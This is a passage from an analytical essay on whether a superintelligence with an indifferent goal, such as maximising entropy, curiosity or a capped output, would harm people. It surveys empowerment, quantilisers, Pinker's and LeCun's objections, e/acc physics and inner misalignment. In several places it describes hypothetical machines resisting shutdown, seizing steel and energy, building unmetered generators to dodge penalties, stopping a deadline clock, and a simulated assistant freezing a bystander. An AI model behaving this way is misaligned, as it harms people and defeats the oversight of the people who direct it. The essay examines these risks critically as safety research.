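The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticised the work in the *New Yorker*. The science writer Ball (2013) reports in *Stuck in the middle again* that one of their complaints was that the physics is made up, because real particles do not look ahead. Ball defends the paper as the kind of "what if" exercise that physicists often find useful. Davis replied that physicists may admire one simple equation that yields something like elementary intelligence, but AI researchers want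 explanatory or computational power and care very little about simplicity. Ball came to share some of Marcus and Davis's scepticism after watching a promotional video in which Entropica supposedly earned money by trading stocks. He could not tell whether it had traded in a real market or a simple simulation.

A technical reply, *Comment* (2013), argues that if time passes in steps and the random jolts are the same everywhere, every starting point has the same path entropy and the force is zero. In an endless corridor, for example, the marble would have 2 bits of path entropy from every square, so nothing would push it anywhere. Wissner-Gross and Freer acknowledge that the force vanishes in uniform surroundings, but they confined their simulated objects to a bounded region, so much of the force in their simulations comes from the walls.

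We could still build a machine that looks ahead, even though real particles do not. Davis's doubt about computing power is more serious, since planning in the real world is much harder than pushing discs around a box. But here we can suppose that somebody has solved that problem, and ask what a superintelligence would do if it wanted to keep as many futures open as possible.

### Whose futures?

For most machines, keeping options open is an instrumental goal. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) interprets Wissner-Gross and Freer's idea this way, saying that an AI system can better achieve its goals by maximising its future options for action. Such a machine gives up options when doing so serves its goal, as a chess player does by delivering checkmate. A machine whose final goal was to keep its options open would never have that reason to give them up. Its final goal would be very like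 the power that Turner and colleagues expect machines to seek as a means to other goals.

Wissner-Gross and Freer describe agents driven by causal entropy as "competing to consume future histories", much as living things compete for materials. An agent that keeps all its options open can leave others with none, as a person would by booking every restaurant table in town for Saturday.

A designer might try to prevent this by drawing the boundary of the system so that it includes people. Path entropy covers everything inside the boundary, so people's possible movements would then count towards the machine's score, but so would those of every molecule. The molecules of a hot gas can follow far more paths than those of a living body, so the machine might score better by vaporising people than by freeing them. If the boundary includes only the machine, people's possible movements don't count towards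 the score at all.

An older measure avoids the problem with the gas. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced "empowerment" in 2005 to measure how much control an agent has over what it will observe. In the notation of Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, it is

ℰ = max<sub>P(*A*)</sub> *I*(*A*; *O*), where *I*(*A*; *O*) = *H*(*O*) − *H*(*O* | *A*).

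*A* is a sequence of actions and *O* is what the agent observes afterwards. *H*(*O*) is the variety of possible observations, and *H*(*O* | *A*) is the variety that remains once we know what the agent did. Subtracting the second from the first removes the variety due to chance, so a cloud of gas that moves unpredictably adds nothing to the result.

The "maximum occupancy principle" goes the other way and rewards variety whether or not the agent controls it. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that an agent maximises the expected value of

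Σ *γ*<sup>*t*</sup> [*α* *H*(*A* | *s*<sub>*t*</sub>) + *β* *H*(*S*′ | *s*<sub>*t*</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*</sub>)].

*H*(*A* | *s*<sub>*t*</sub>) is the variety of its actions, and *H*(*S*′ | *s*<sub>*t*</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*</sub>) is the variety of states that might follow each action. The weights *α* and *β* set how much each counts, and *γ* reduces the value of later steps.

A machine with four buttons and four rooms illustrates how these goals differ. The machine presses one button, which sends it to a room. The table gives each score in bits. Scores that depend on how the machine chooses a button are calculated as if it chooses at random.

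| What the buttons do | Path entropy (rooms only) | Empowerment | Maximum occupancy, *α* = 1, *β* = 0 | Maximum occupancy, *α* = *β* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each leads to its own room | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Each leads to a random room | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| All lead to the same room | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

With *β* = 0, the machine would be rewarded for pressing buttons that do nothing, which may sound harmless. With nine possible actions, the score for each step cannot exceed ln 9, or about 2.2 nats. If *γ* is 0.99, the total over all future steps cannot exceed about 220, however much of the solar system the machine controls.

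But the machine gets this total only if it survives to keep pressing. A dead or disconnected agent has one "action", staying as it is, which scores zero for ever. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues say their theory therefore includes a survival instinct, and Kiefer argues that the agents' apparently purposeful behaviour depends on it. A machine like this would resist being switched off because that would directly set back its final goal. If the designer let extra actions count, it would also have a reason to gain them, for example by building itself new limbs.

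In simulations, maximum-occupancy agents move around and vary their behaviour. A simulated mouse that maximised the variety of its own actions teased a cat and led it round an obstacle, which left the food unguarded. It circled in both directions about equally often, while a mouse rewarded only for staying alive went clockwise up to 90 per cent of the time. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, put agents in a grid of 25 squares with food in two opposite corners. The agents could not tell from a distance whether a corner held any food. Maximum-occupancy agents travelled between the corners, while agents that maximised empowerment mostly stayed near one of them. On this small evidence, an empowerment maximiser might disturb its surroundings less, though both kinds use resources to keep going.

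Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested how an agent would treat another creature's freedom by giving it a lever that opened or closed a fence around its pet. With *β* = 0, only the agent's own actions counted towards its reward, and it left the fence open about half the time, so the pet spent most of its time confined. With *α* and *β* both at 1, the pet's wandering also counted, and the agent left the fence open nearly all the time. They describe this as a basic form of altruism. But the simulated pet moved at random, so a clockwork toy that did the same would have given the agent just as much reward, and an agent that could buy a thousand such toys would have little reason to keep the pet.

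### The randomness bonus

Engineers already use a kind of entropy when they train AI systems. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to get more reward, they often add a bonus for varied actions so that the system doesn't settle too early on one approach. The system then maximises reward plus the entropy of its choices multiplied by a weight, *α*.

Suppose two actions would bring total rewards of 10 and 9. With *α* = 1, the system picks the better action about 73 per cent of the time, and with *α* = 0.1, more than 99.99 per cent of the time. The reward still mostly determines what the system does, as Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues point out when they distinguish this method from their own. Although the method is called "maximum entropy" reinforcement learning, the bonus depends only on how evenly the system spreads its probabilities over the actions it could take,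 so it cannot earn the bonus by burning forests or boiling seawater.

### Keeping someone else's options open

Perhaps a machine could maximise a person's empowerment instead of its own. That goal would not be wholly indifferent, since it would refer to that person, but it would still be indifferent to everybody else.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested this in grids of 25 squares containing walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. They trained the assistant to increase the user's control over the next three steps, then compared the bystander's control with what it was when the assistant acted at random. They generated a hundred layouts for each of four sets of abilities.

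| What the assistant could do | Bystander lost control when the assistant maximised the user's empowerment | Bystander lost control when the assistant guessed and served the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% of layouts | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In some layouts, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. In others, the bystander started trapped in a corner. The assistant could have freed it by moving one box, but had no reason to because the user's goal never appeared in that corner.

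To explain the result in the last row, Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant serving a guessed goal treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop them. They calculated empowerment by assuming that the bystander would move at random, so an assistant that maximised empowerment had already allowed for the movements and had less to gain by stopping them.

These are small simulated worlds, and the bystander never learned to fight back. Empowering one person did not always harm the bystander, who did no worse with the most capable assistant than with a random one in 73 per cent of the layouts. But nothing in the assistant's goal protected the bystander, and how the bystander fared depended on the furniture and on a detail of the calculation.

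Yang and colleagues also tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the goal. The new goal increased the bystander's control in 52 per cent of the 106 layouts where the user's assistant had reduced it, and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result. The method also requires the designer to choose whose empowerment counts and how much weight each person gets, so the goal is no longer indifferent.

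### Curiosity

When Elon Musk founded the AI company xAI in 2023, he said he wanted a "maximally curious" AI that tried to understand the universe. He expected it to be on humanity's side because "humanity is just much more interesting than not", much as he finds Earth far more interesting than Mars. He also thought this was better than programming morality into it, because somebody would have to decide whose morality to use.

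A superintelligence that sought knowledge would have more reason to spare us than an entropy maximiser would, at least until it had studied us. As far as we know, nothing else in the universe writes novels or runs stock exchanges, so it would lose a great deal by destroying us first. But it could learn about us without treating us well or even keeping us alive.

The blogger Scott Alexander responds to Musk's remarks in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). He argues that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that the flies are usually harmed as a result. A curious machine might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or make half of humanity suffer as a control group. It might dissect a few thousand people to learn the general principles, then study simulations of the rest because they need fewer resources. Once it understood people, it would want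 to study something else, just as scientists have built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen and then gone back to other experiments. Alexander predicts that a curious superintelligence would eventually take the Earth apart to build a very large particle accelerator.

It also matters why the machine wants knowledge. A forum post, *maximal curiousity is not useful*, observes that the most common reason to care about truth is that it helps to make useful predictions. If a machine wants knowledge for that reason, knowledge is an instrumental goal, and how the machine treats people depends on what it wants the predictions for.

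If knowledge is the final goal, the designer has to say what counts as knowledge. Suppose the machine gets a point for every bit of information it did not expect. A screen of static with a million random black or white pixels gives it a million points per frame, and it can never learn to predict the next frame. Alexander mentions this danger, and Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues observed something similar in a simulated house where one room moved agents about at random. The more weight agents gave to unpredictable states, the more time they spent in that room. Agents that gave more weight to the future spent less time there, because they had to be able to find food.

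A better definition of curiosity, and probably one closer to what Musk had in mind, would reward the machine for improving its predictions. Static would then be worthless to the machine, since it can't get better at predicting it, and people would be valuable as long as it was still learning to predict them. But Alexander's point about the rats applies here, because a superintelligence that learned quickly would soon have little left to gain from us.

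In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares make the objection more briefly, arguing that happy, healthy, free humans are not an especially efficient way to produce truths. They also doubt that anyone could reliably give a machine this goal. They cite xAI's chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after xAI told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. This is evidence of poor control over a chatbot, but only weak evidence about what a truly curious superintelligence would do.

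Alexander would rather have a machine that follows orders than one whose final goal is curiosity. The owner of an obedient machine could order it to be curious, then tell it to stop if it started to vivisect people. An owner who had made curiosity the final goal could not correct the mistake that way.

### Exactly one hundred items

Another approach is to keep the strange goal but limit it, making it a capped goal. For example, a factory owner might give a machine a score of 1 for making exactly a hundred items and 0 for any other number, so that it has no use for the steel needed to make another.

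But a maximiser with a capped goal still maximises its *expected* score, which here is the probability that it has succeeded. Suppose that after making the items it estimates a 1 per cent chance that it has miscounted, and that each independent check cuts the chance of error by a factor of ten. One check raises its expected score from 0.99 to 0.999, and a second raises it to 0.9999. The gains shrink but never reach zero, and nothing in its goal counts against further checking. It will therefore prefer a seventh check to stopping after six, even if the seventh requires building a new laboratory.

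Once the machine has ruled out miscounting, it can turn to less likely problems. Its camera might be faulty, somebody might have tampered with its memory, or a visitor might pocket an item before the final count. It can reduce these risks by building more cameras, guarding the factory and keeping visitors out, all of which takes land and energy. So although the cap means it has no reason to take the Earth's steel to make more items, it still has a reason to take that steel for instruments and fences.

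In an ordinary computer, rounding might end the process. The usual format for decimal numbers rounds a number to 1 if it falls short of 1 by much less than 10<sup>−16</sup>, so the computed probability of success would stop rising after fourteen or fifteen checks. But a programmer could remove this limit, perhaps without noticing, by storing the probability of failure instead, since the same format can represent numbers smaller than 10<sup>−300</sup>.

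Another remedy is to penalise the machine for the resources it uses. Suppose each check subtracts 0.0001 from its score. The first check adds 0.009 and the second 0.0009, but the third would add only 0.00009, which is less than the penalty, so the machine stops after two. This solves the problem as long as the penalty covers everything the machine does. If it covers only the electricity measured by the factory's meter, the machine can build its own generator, or a second machine whose electricity use nobody measures.

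A penalty for using materials also needs a cap on the points the machine can earn. A machine that gets one point for every paperclip and loses half a point for the materials still gains half a point on each, so it will keep making them for as long as it can find steel.

### Good enough, and soon

"Satisficing" means accepting any option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. The economist Herbert Simon coined the term in the 1950s to describe how people and companies often make decisions. A satisficing machine might accept any plan with at least a 99 per cent chance of producing exactly a hundred items, so in the example it would not need to check even once.

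This rule doesn't determine which acceptable plan the machine will choose. Making the items and going idle has a 99 per cent chance of success, but so does turning the county into a laboratory for counting them. If the machine considers simple plans first and takes the first one that passes, it will probably do something sensible. If it chooses by some other method, the threshold offers no protection. It might even build a maximiser to do the job, since that plan would easily pass the 99 per cent mark.

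The owner could set a deadline, so that only the number of items at six o'clock tomorrow evening counts. The machine would then have to do all its checking by six, and would have no reason to do anything afterwards. The protection this gives depends on what the machine can do in a day. A machine with ordinary factory equipment could not do much harm in that time, but one that could build factories very fast might do a great deal. The machine would also be indifferent to everything that happened after six, so if the quickest process would poison the town's water at seven, the deadline would give it no reason to choose another.

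Deadlines are riskier when the goal has no cap. A machine designed to make as many paperclips as possible before a clock reads six has an incentive to stop the clock, because it could then keep making more.

Many designers use a gentler version, in which later results count for less, but it is surprisingly weak. Suppose an entropy maximiser gives each year's production 90 per cent of the weight of the year before. The 300 K shell round the Sun would produce entropy about 2.6 billion times as fast as the Earth does now. The machine would prefer the shell to the Earth's present production even if it had to wait two centuries for it, because 0.9<sup>200</sup> is about one part in 1.4 billion. To make the shell unattractive, the designer would have to reduce the weight of later years much more steeply, and the machine might then burn whatever was nearest.

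### Choosing at random from ordinary plans

AI safety researchers have also proposed the "quantiliser", which keeps the machine's goal but changes how it chooses a plan. It starts with the plans that people might ordinarily follow, each with the probability that somebody would follow it. It ranks these plans by how well it expects them to achieve the goal, then picks one at random from the top fraction *q*, such as the best hundredth.

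A quantiliser cannot make any plan more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was among ordinary people. If one plan in a billion would cause a catastrophe, a quantiliser with *q* = 1/100 has at most one chance in ten million of choosing such a plan. This limit holds even if the catastrophic plans have the highest scores, in which case a maximiser would choose one of them.

A quantiliser handles the hundred items well. Ordinary workers make the items, count them once or twice and stop, and hardly any of them would seize a power station to run more cameras. Seizing it might raise the chance of success from 0.9999 to 0.99999, but the quantiliser would still be at most a hundred times as likely as an ordinary worker to choose that plan.

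The guarantee depends on how good the starting list is. If the designer lists every possible sequence of signals to the machine's motors and treats them all as equally likely, the list no longer represents what people would do, and nobody knows how many of the sequences are dangerous. The risk also adds up over repeated choices, so a machine that made a million such choices, each with one chance in ten million of catastrophe, would run a total risk of nearly 10 per cent.

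A quantiliser also lacks much of what makes a superintelligence attractive. If its list consists of what factory workers do, it will run a factory about as well as the best 1% of them. An owner who wanted better results could have it choose from the best millionth, but it might then be a million times as likely to pick a dangerous plan as a random choice from the list would be. As *q* shrinks, the quantiliser behaves more like a maximiser.

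## Would anyone choose such a goal?

Companies want machines that design drugs, write software or answer customers, and have no use for one that maximises entropy or paperclips. So someone can accept that an indifferent superintelligence would be deadly and still doubt that a sane developer would ever build one.

### Engines and brakes

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), the psychologist Steven Pinker calls the paperclip story "self-refuting" because it needs people gifted enough to design an all-powerful machine, yet foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. He argues that real engineers develop a technology in small steps, make it satisfy several conditions at once and keep adjusting it for safety. He points out that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent since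 their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. In a letter that the biologist Jerry Coyne posted as *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (Why Evolution Is True, 2019), Pinker adds that nobody builds complex technology to do one thing regardless of the consequences, and that even his food processor has a safety guard.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, gives much the same answer. In a WIRED interview reposted by AIPressRoom, he responded to the paperclip example by comparing a machine without guardrails to a car with a thousand-horsepower engine and no brakes.

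Present AI systems don't look much like entropy maximisers either. As LeCun explains in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), people rate a language model's answers or write better ones, and training adjusts the model towards the good answers. For programs and mathematical proofs, a computer can check the answers. The resulting score combines many human judgements and separate tests, and doesn't include any physical quantity such as entropy.

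People who worry about indifferent goals largely agree. They chose the paperclip example partly because nobody was likely to build such a machine.

The objection is therefore very strong against the paperclip example, but weaker as a general assurance. Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer is "Don't build one", which helps only people who know what they are building. *Enlightened Concerns of Tomorrow*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that somebody might build such a machine by accident.

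A machine with entropy as its final goal could know exactly what its makers would have preferred and still pursue entropy. Pinker also argues that a machine clever enough to rewire brains would not misunderstand its instructions so badly, but this machine would not have misunderstood anything. He writes in the same essay that being smart is not the same as wanting something.

LeCun's point about testing is better, though it depends on people surviving the tests. In Time's *Yann LeCun*, he says that nobody in 1960 would have put a thousand people on an untested jet and hoped that it didn't blow up. The magazine added a note that aviation became as safe as it is through trial and error. Investigators could study the wreckage of one airliner before engineers designed the next, but an accident with a superintelligence might leave nobody alive to investigate. The comparison therefore supports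 long testing of weaker machines more than it supports confidence about the first very powerful one.

LeCun does not think present methods are good enough for that machine. In lecture slides, LeCun (2024) asks for systems that are safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". He proposes "objective-driven AI", in which a machine searches for actions that achieve an explicit objective without breaking its guardrails. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, a summary of one of his talks, he expects such systems to be safe by construction. He told WIRED that nobody had yet demonstrated such a system.

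An objective-driven machine would be closer to the maximisers of the thought experiments than present chatbots are. A chatbot gets whatever goals it has indirectly, from its training. The designer of an objective-driven machine would write its goal into it directly, and could make that goal maximising entropy. The machine's safety would depend on who sets the objective and on whether the guardrails work.

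Guardrails sometimes fail. In October 2026 LeCun dismissed the danger of extinction in an interview with Fortune, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, reports that LeCun blamed rogue AI agents on leaky sandboxes, the sealed-off environments in which developers run agents they don't yet trust. If he is right, those incidents don't show that the agents had sinister goals, but they do show that well-funded engineers built some guardrails that didn't work.

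### The will of the universe

Effective accelerationists have come closer than anyone else to praising entropy. Beff Jezos, a pseudonym of the physicist Guillaume Verdon, set out the physics behind the movement in 2022 in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Life began through "dissipative adaptation", in which matter rearranges itself to draw energy from its surroundings and uses that energy to persist and make copies of itself.
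2. The universe therefore favours futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy.
3. Evolution is a special case of this process, and intelligence is a faster version of it, because a creature that recognises patterns finds more resources. Companies and states compete for resources in a similar way, so capitalism is a form of intelligence too.
4. People should help the process along instead of slowing it down.

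Jezos calls this following the "will of the universe". He says the movement has no particular allegiance to biological life. He considers himself a post-humanist because he thinks intelligence will have to move into non-biological materials to reach the stars.

Jezos never suggests giving a machine the goal of maximising entropy, though his words can be read that way. He describes matter in nature as converting free energy into entropy, but the aim he states for the movement is for civilisations to convert it into utility. He wants to preserve "the very special state of matter that is life and intelligence itself", and he expects larger minds to be conscious. His practical proposals are free markets, light regulation, and work on moving intelligence into other materials.

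Suppose a civilisation could either live on a star's light for a few billion years or drop the star into a black hole at once. The black hole would yield enormously more entropy. Everything else in the *Notes* suggests that Jezos would choose the civilisation, in which case he sees entropy as a large by-product of a thriving civilisation rather than as his final goal.

Jezos's indifference to the human form is a more serious worry than his interest in entropy, because somebody could accept human replacement without caring about entropy. He argues that attachment to the human form will someday look as parochial as the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. But that belief was a factual mistake, and wanting your children to live is not a mistake. He also argues that we would not exist if every species among our ancestors had feared its successors. That gives us a reason to be glad that our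 ancestors didn't stop us, but it doesn't follow that they had a reason to welcome us.

He also says we need not worry about intelligent "zombies", machines that think but experience nothing, because conscious minds would outcompete them. He offers no evidence for this claim, though a great deal depends on it. If consciousness used energy that an unconscious rival could put into growth, competition would eliminate consciousness.

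Jezos bases his case against central control on a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher. In Jezos's version, the average fitness of a population changes in proportion to the variance in fitness among its members. He argues that planners suppress variance and so make a society worse at adapting. But fitness in Fisher's theorem means success in reproducing. A market with plenty of variance might adapt very quickly to a world in which machines do everything more cheaply than people, and it could do so by eliminating people.

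### How far dissipation explains life

The physics in the first two steps comes from Jeremy England, who studies systems that an outside energy source keeps away from equilibrium. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a forum post, examines his theory and whether it can support the movement's claims.

England started from a result that Gavin Crooks published in 1999. For a system in contact with surroundings at a steady temperature,

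P(forward)/P(reverse) = *e*<sup>Δ*S*/*k*</sup>.

P(forward) is the probability that the system goes from one detailed arrangement to another, and P(reverse) is the probability that it runs exactly backwards. Δ*S* is the entropy that the forward process adds to the surroundings. When friction stops a 170-gram billiard ball rolling at two metres a second, 0.34 joules turn into heat, which at room temperature adds about 8 × 10<sup>19</sup> *k* of entropy. The forward process is therefore *e*<sup>80,000,000,000,000,000,000</sup> times as likely as the reverse, in which the atoms of the cloth would all have to push the ball back to where it started.

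England extended this to compare two large-scale outcomes, B and C, that a system might reach from the same starting point in the same time. The logarithm of P(B)/P(C) is a sum of four terms, which favour B if

- B is closer to thermal equilibrium than C;
- the system could get back to its starting point more easily from B;
- the routes to B dissipate more work on average, where "dissipate" means turn into waste heat;
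- the amount of dissipation varies less between one route to B and another.

The outcome with more dissipation is more likely if the other terms are equal, but often they aren't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that B's extra dissipation adds 20 to the sum, but getting back from B takes so many unlikely steps that the second term subtracts 30. The total is −10, so C is about 22,000 times as likely as B.

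The theory also requires surroundings that absorb heat and an outside force that does work on the system. The Earth meets both conditions, because sunlight drives it and it radiates heat into space. As far as anyone knows, nothing outside the universe does work on it, so the theory does not apply to the universe as a whole. England's result therefore does not support the idea of a "will of the universe".

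The goal of maximising entropy does not clearly favour life on the Earth either. Sunlight that falls on a tree ends up as heat, as it does on bare soil, but through more steps. Lifeless Mercury receives about as much sunlight in total as the Earth, because it is smaller but nearer the Sun. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* concludes that a tree makes little difference to the production of entropy. This is not quite right, because plants are often darker than the ground they cover. A forest that reflects 15 per cent of the light absorbs about 30 per cent more than sand that reflects 35 per cent, and produces correspondingly more entropy. But black paint would produce more entropy than the forest, so the difference gives little reason to favour intelligence.

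England's equation may well be correct, and the post finds no mistake in it. But to predict whether life will appear on a planet, one must first work out the planet's chemistry in great detail, which a general principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

If dissipation were all that mattered, black holes would be far better than living things, because matter yields much more entropy in a black hole than in a living body. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* adds that even among things that copy themselves, the best dissipator might not be humans but "a mindless paperclipper".

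### The maximum entropy production principle

Another hypothesis, the maximum entropy production principle, sounds even more favourable to Jezos. It predicts that a system able to carry a steady flow of energy in many different ways will settle into the one that produces entropy fastest.

The Earth's atmosphere and oceans carry heat from the tropics to the poles. Suppose that without this flow the tropics would be at 300 K and the polar regions at 240 K, and that every two watts moved from a square metre of the tropics to a square metre near the poles cools the tropical square by 1 K and warms the polar one by 1 K. A flow of *X* watts produces entropy at a rate of *X*(1/*T*<sub>cold</sub> − 1/*T*<sub>hot</sub>).

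| Heat flow (W) | Tropics (K) | Polar regions (K) | Entropy production (mW/K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 240 | 0 |
| 15 | 292.5 | 247.5 | 9.3 |
| 30 | 285 | 255 | 12.4 |
| 45 | 277.5 | 262.5 | 9.3 |
| 60 | 270 | 270 | 0 |

Entropy production is zero when no heat flows between the two regions, and also when the flow is so large that they reach the same temperature. It is highest somewhere in between, and the principle predicts that the climate will settle near that maximum.

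In the 1970s the climate scientist Garth Paltridge applied this idea to a simple model of the Earth. He got temperatures and heat flows close to the observed ones without describing the winds and currents in detail. But the principle has no generally accepted derivation from more basic physics, and it cannot hold everywhere. A planet with hardly any air, for example, cannot carry heat at the rate the principle would predict.

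Even where the principle works, it is much weaker than Jezos's argument requires. It picks out one flow among those that the planet's sunlight, air and oceans allow, and that flow accounts for only about one per cent of the Earth's entropy production. Nearly all of that production comes from turning sunlight into infrared. A perfectly black Earth would produce more entropy than the real one, yet after four and a half billion years the planet still has bright clouds and ice. A defender can treat the clouds and ice as fixed and apply the maximum within those limits. The principle then describes what a system does under given conditions, and gives no reason to expect anything to remove those conditions to produce more entropy.

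### From "nature tends to" to "we should"

Even if all this physics supported Jezos, the fourth step of his argument would need another premise, because it moves from what happens to what people ought to do. David Hume complained about this kind of move in the eighteenth century.

In a comment below the *Notes*, a reader imagines a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines. He tells her that her death is the will of the universe and spends the appointment describing the useful nitrogen her body will return to the soil. He may be right about the nitrogen, but that gives her no reason to die.

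*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* adds that a tendency we can choose to resist can hardly be a law, since nobody can choose to disobey a law such as gravity. If the universe were certain to fill up with faster dissipators, accelerationists would not need to promote them. But if the outcome depends on what people choose, the tendency leaves the choice open, just as nature's tendency to kill many infants left people free to invent vaccines.

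Jezos could reply that the argument also assumes that more intelligence and consciousness would be good. He seems to believe this, and many people who reject his physics would agree with some version of it. But the argument then depends on the value of minds. Anyone who values minds should check whether each new source of entropy contains them, and would have no reason to want a machine that counted only entropy.

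### The rabbit and its burrow

*On the possibility of deep alignment* (Kiefer, August 2025) is a more careful attempt to connect entropy with value. Kiefer argues that living things basically maximise entropy under constraints, rather than reward, and that the constraints play a part like that of rewards. Kiefer compares life to a fire. Whoever builds a fire arranges the kindling and logs and leaves a gap for air, but the hot fuel burns by itself. In this account, the body and brain are the arrangement of logs, and movement, curiosity and desire come from the burning.

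The mathematics uses a quantity called free energy, which in information theory has the form

*F* = E<sub>*Q*</sub>[−ln *P*(*s*)] − *H*(*Q*).

*Q* gives the probability that the creature is in each state *s*, and *H*(*Q*) is the entropy of that distribution. *P* encodes the constraints by giving a high probability to the states in which that kind of creature belongs. Making *F* small means spreading out over as many states as possible while avoiding those that *P* makes unlikely.

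What any such account predicts depends on the constraints. Suppose a rabbit can be in its burrow or in one of three fields. If *P* gives each place a probability of a quarter, *F* is lowest when the rabbit divides its time equally, and the entropy has its highest possible value, 2 bits. If *P* gives the burrow 97 per cent and each field 1 per cent, *F* is lowest when the rabbit spends 97 per cent of its time in the burrow, and the entropy is only about 0.24 bits. Both rabbits maximise entropy under constraints, so we need to know the constraints to predict where each will spend its time, and we don't need to know anything else.

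Kiefer accepts much of this. Kiefer treats specific values as constraints, and admits that plankton are "deeply aligned" with human beings on this account. Agreement about anything in particular depends on a similar scale of life, a similar culture and a similar history of learning. A person's love for their children, or dislike of cruelty, must therefore be among the constraints, and a machine designed only to maximise entropy would lack them. Kiefer says that the tendency to maximise entropy, without any constraints, ends in thermal equilibrium on the largest scale, which is the heat death that Tegmark thought hardly anyone would want.

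At one point the essay tries to derive value from entropy itself. The philosopher G. E. Moore argued that however completely we describe a situation in factual terms, we can still ask whether it is good. Kiefer suggests that entropy measures what a description leaves open, and so might be the source of value. But entropy measures the facts that a description leaves out, so it would fall to zero if the description were complete. Moore's question would remain, because it isn't about missing facts.

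Kiefer does not propose building an entropy maximiser, and argues that ordinary digital computers cannot have real motives, because they work only if they suppress the random fluctuations in their matter that a living brain uses. Kiefer nevertheless recommends great caution about machines that would use these fluctuations, and would therefore be alive in the essay's sense. Even if Kiefer is right about digital computers, a machine could still take the Earth apart without having motives of this kind.

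### Who might still choose it

Someone might still choose an indifferent goal for reasons of their own. To choose entropy, they would have to hold a much more extreme view than Jezos and prefer a black hole to a civilisation, and it is hard to name anyone who does. They would also need control of a superintelligence, and colleagues who either agreed or didn't notice.

The fact that hardly anyone would choose an indifferent goal is reassuring only while few people can set a superintelligence's goals. Suppose one person in a million would choose such a goal if they could. If ten people, no more likely to do so than anyone else, set the goals of the first superintelligences, the chance that at least one of them chooses an indifferent goal is about one in a hundred thousand. If a million people can set the goals, the chance is 63 per cent. The chance of disaster could be lower, because by then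 there might be other superintelligences with ordinary goals and good reasons to stop the one with the indifferent goal.

Someone might choose such a goal out of malice or as a prank. In April 2023 an anonymous user gave a simple agent, built on an OpenAI model, the goal of destroying humanity. It searched the web for powerful weapons and posted threats on Twitter. But that goal was hostile, not indifferent. Somebody who wants people dead would do better to ask for that directly than to ask for entropy and hope that deaths follow, so malice adds little to the chance of an entropy maximiser in particular.

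Carelessness is more likely than either. A government that wants economic growth might ask a machine to maximise the country's energy use, because the two have usually risen together and energy use is easy to measure. A medical charity might ask a machine to minimise the number of cancer cases. The Alignment Forum entry on the paperclip maximiser points out that a machine could do that by vaporising everybody. Both goals are more sensible than maximising paperclips, but neither requires humans to survive.

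Pinker's engineers would probably catch both mistakes. The first machine would propose filling a desert with electric heaters, and the second would recommend killing patients. Anyone who read these plans would reject them. Reviewing plans works well when a bad goal leads to bad plans from the start.

Testing is less likely to reveal a bad goal when pursuing that goal gives people what they want for a long time. Suppose a company tells its machine to maximise the amount of computing it sells. At first the only buyers are people and their businesses, so the machine has to build what they want, and the owners and customers are delighted. Years later it owns enough other companies to buy computing from itself. Sales can then keep rising without any human customers, and the machine could use those customers' electricity to produce more computing. No test from the early years would have shown a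 problem, because pleasing people was the best way to raise sales until the machine could trade with itself.

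## Could training produce such a goal without anyone choosing it?

Unlike the company that sells computing, which chose its machine's goal, developers of present AI systems mostly don't write goals into them. They train a system until it behaves as they want, and it may end up pursuing a goal that nobody chose. This possibility is the main reply to Pinker and LeCun, who object that no sane engineer would build a paperclip maximiser.

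The reply shows that an indifferent goal could arise by accident. The probability is much harder to judge, and published estimates of a closely related risk differ by a factor of at least 250.

### From paperclips to squiggles

A neural network is a mathematical formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program gives the network a problem, scores its answer, and nudges each weight in the direction that would have raised the score. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). After enough nudges, the network may be extremely good at the task. But the program scores only what the network does, and no line of code specifies what the network is trying to achieve, if anything.

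AI safety researchers therefore distinguish two ways of ending up with the wrong goal. In outer misalignment, the designers reward something they don't really want, as the computing company did. In inner misalignment, they reward the right thing, but the trained system acquires a different goal.

Yudkowsky meant the paperclip story as a case of inner misalignment, though most people understood it differently. In the Alignment Forum's newer version, the machine's internal processes end up with the goal of making tiny molecular squiggles, which no one would have asked it to make.

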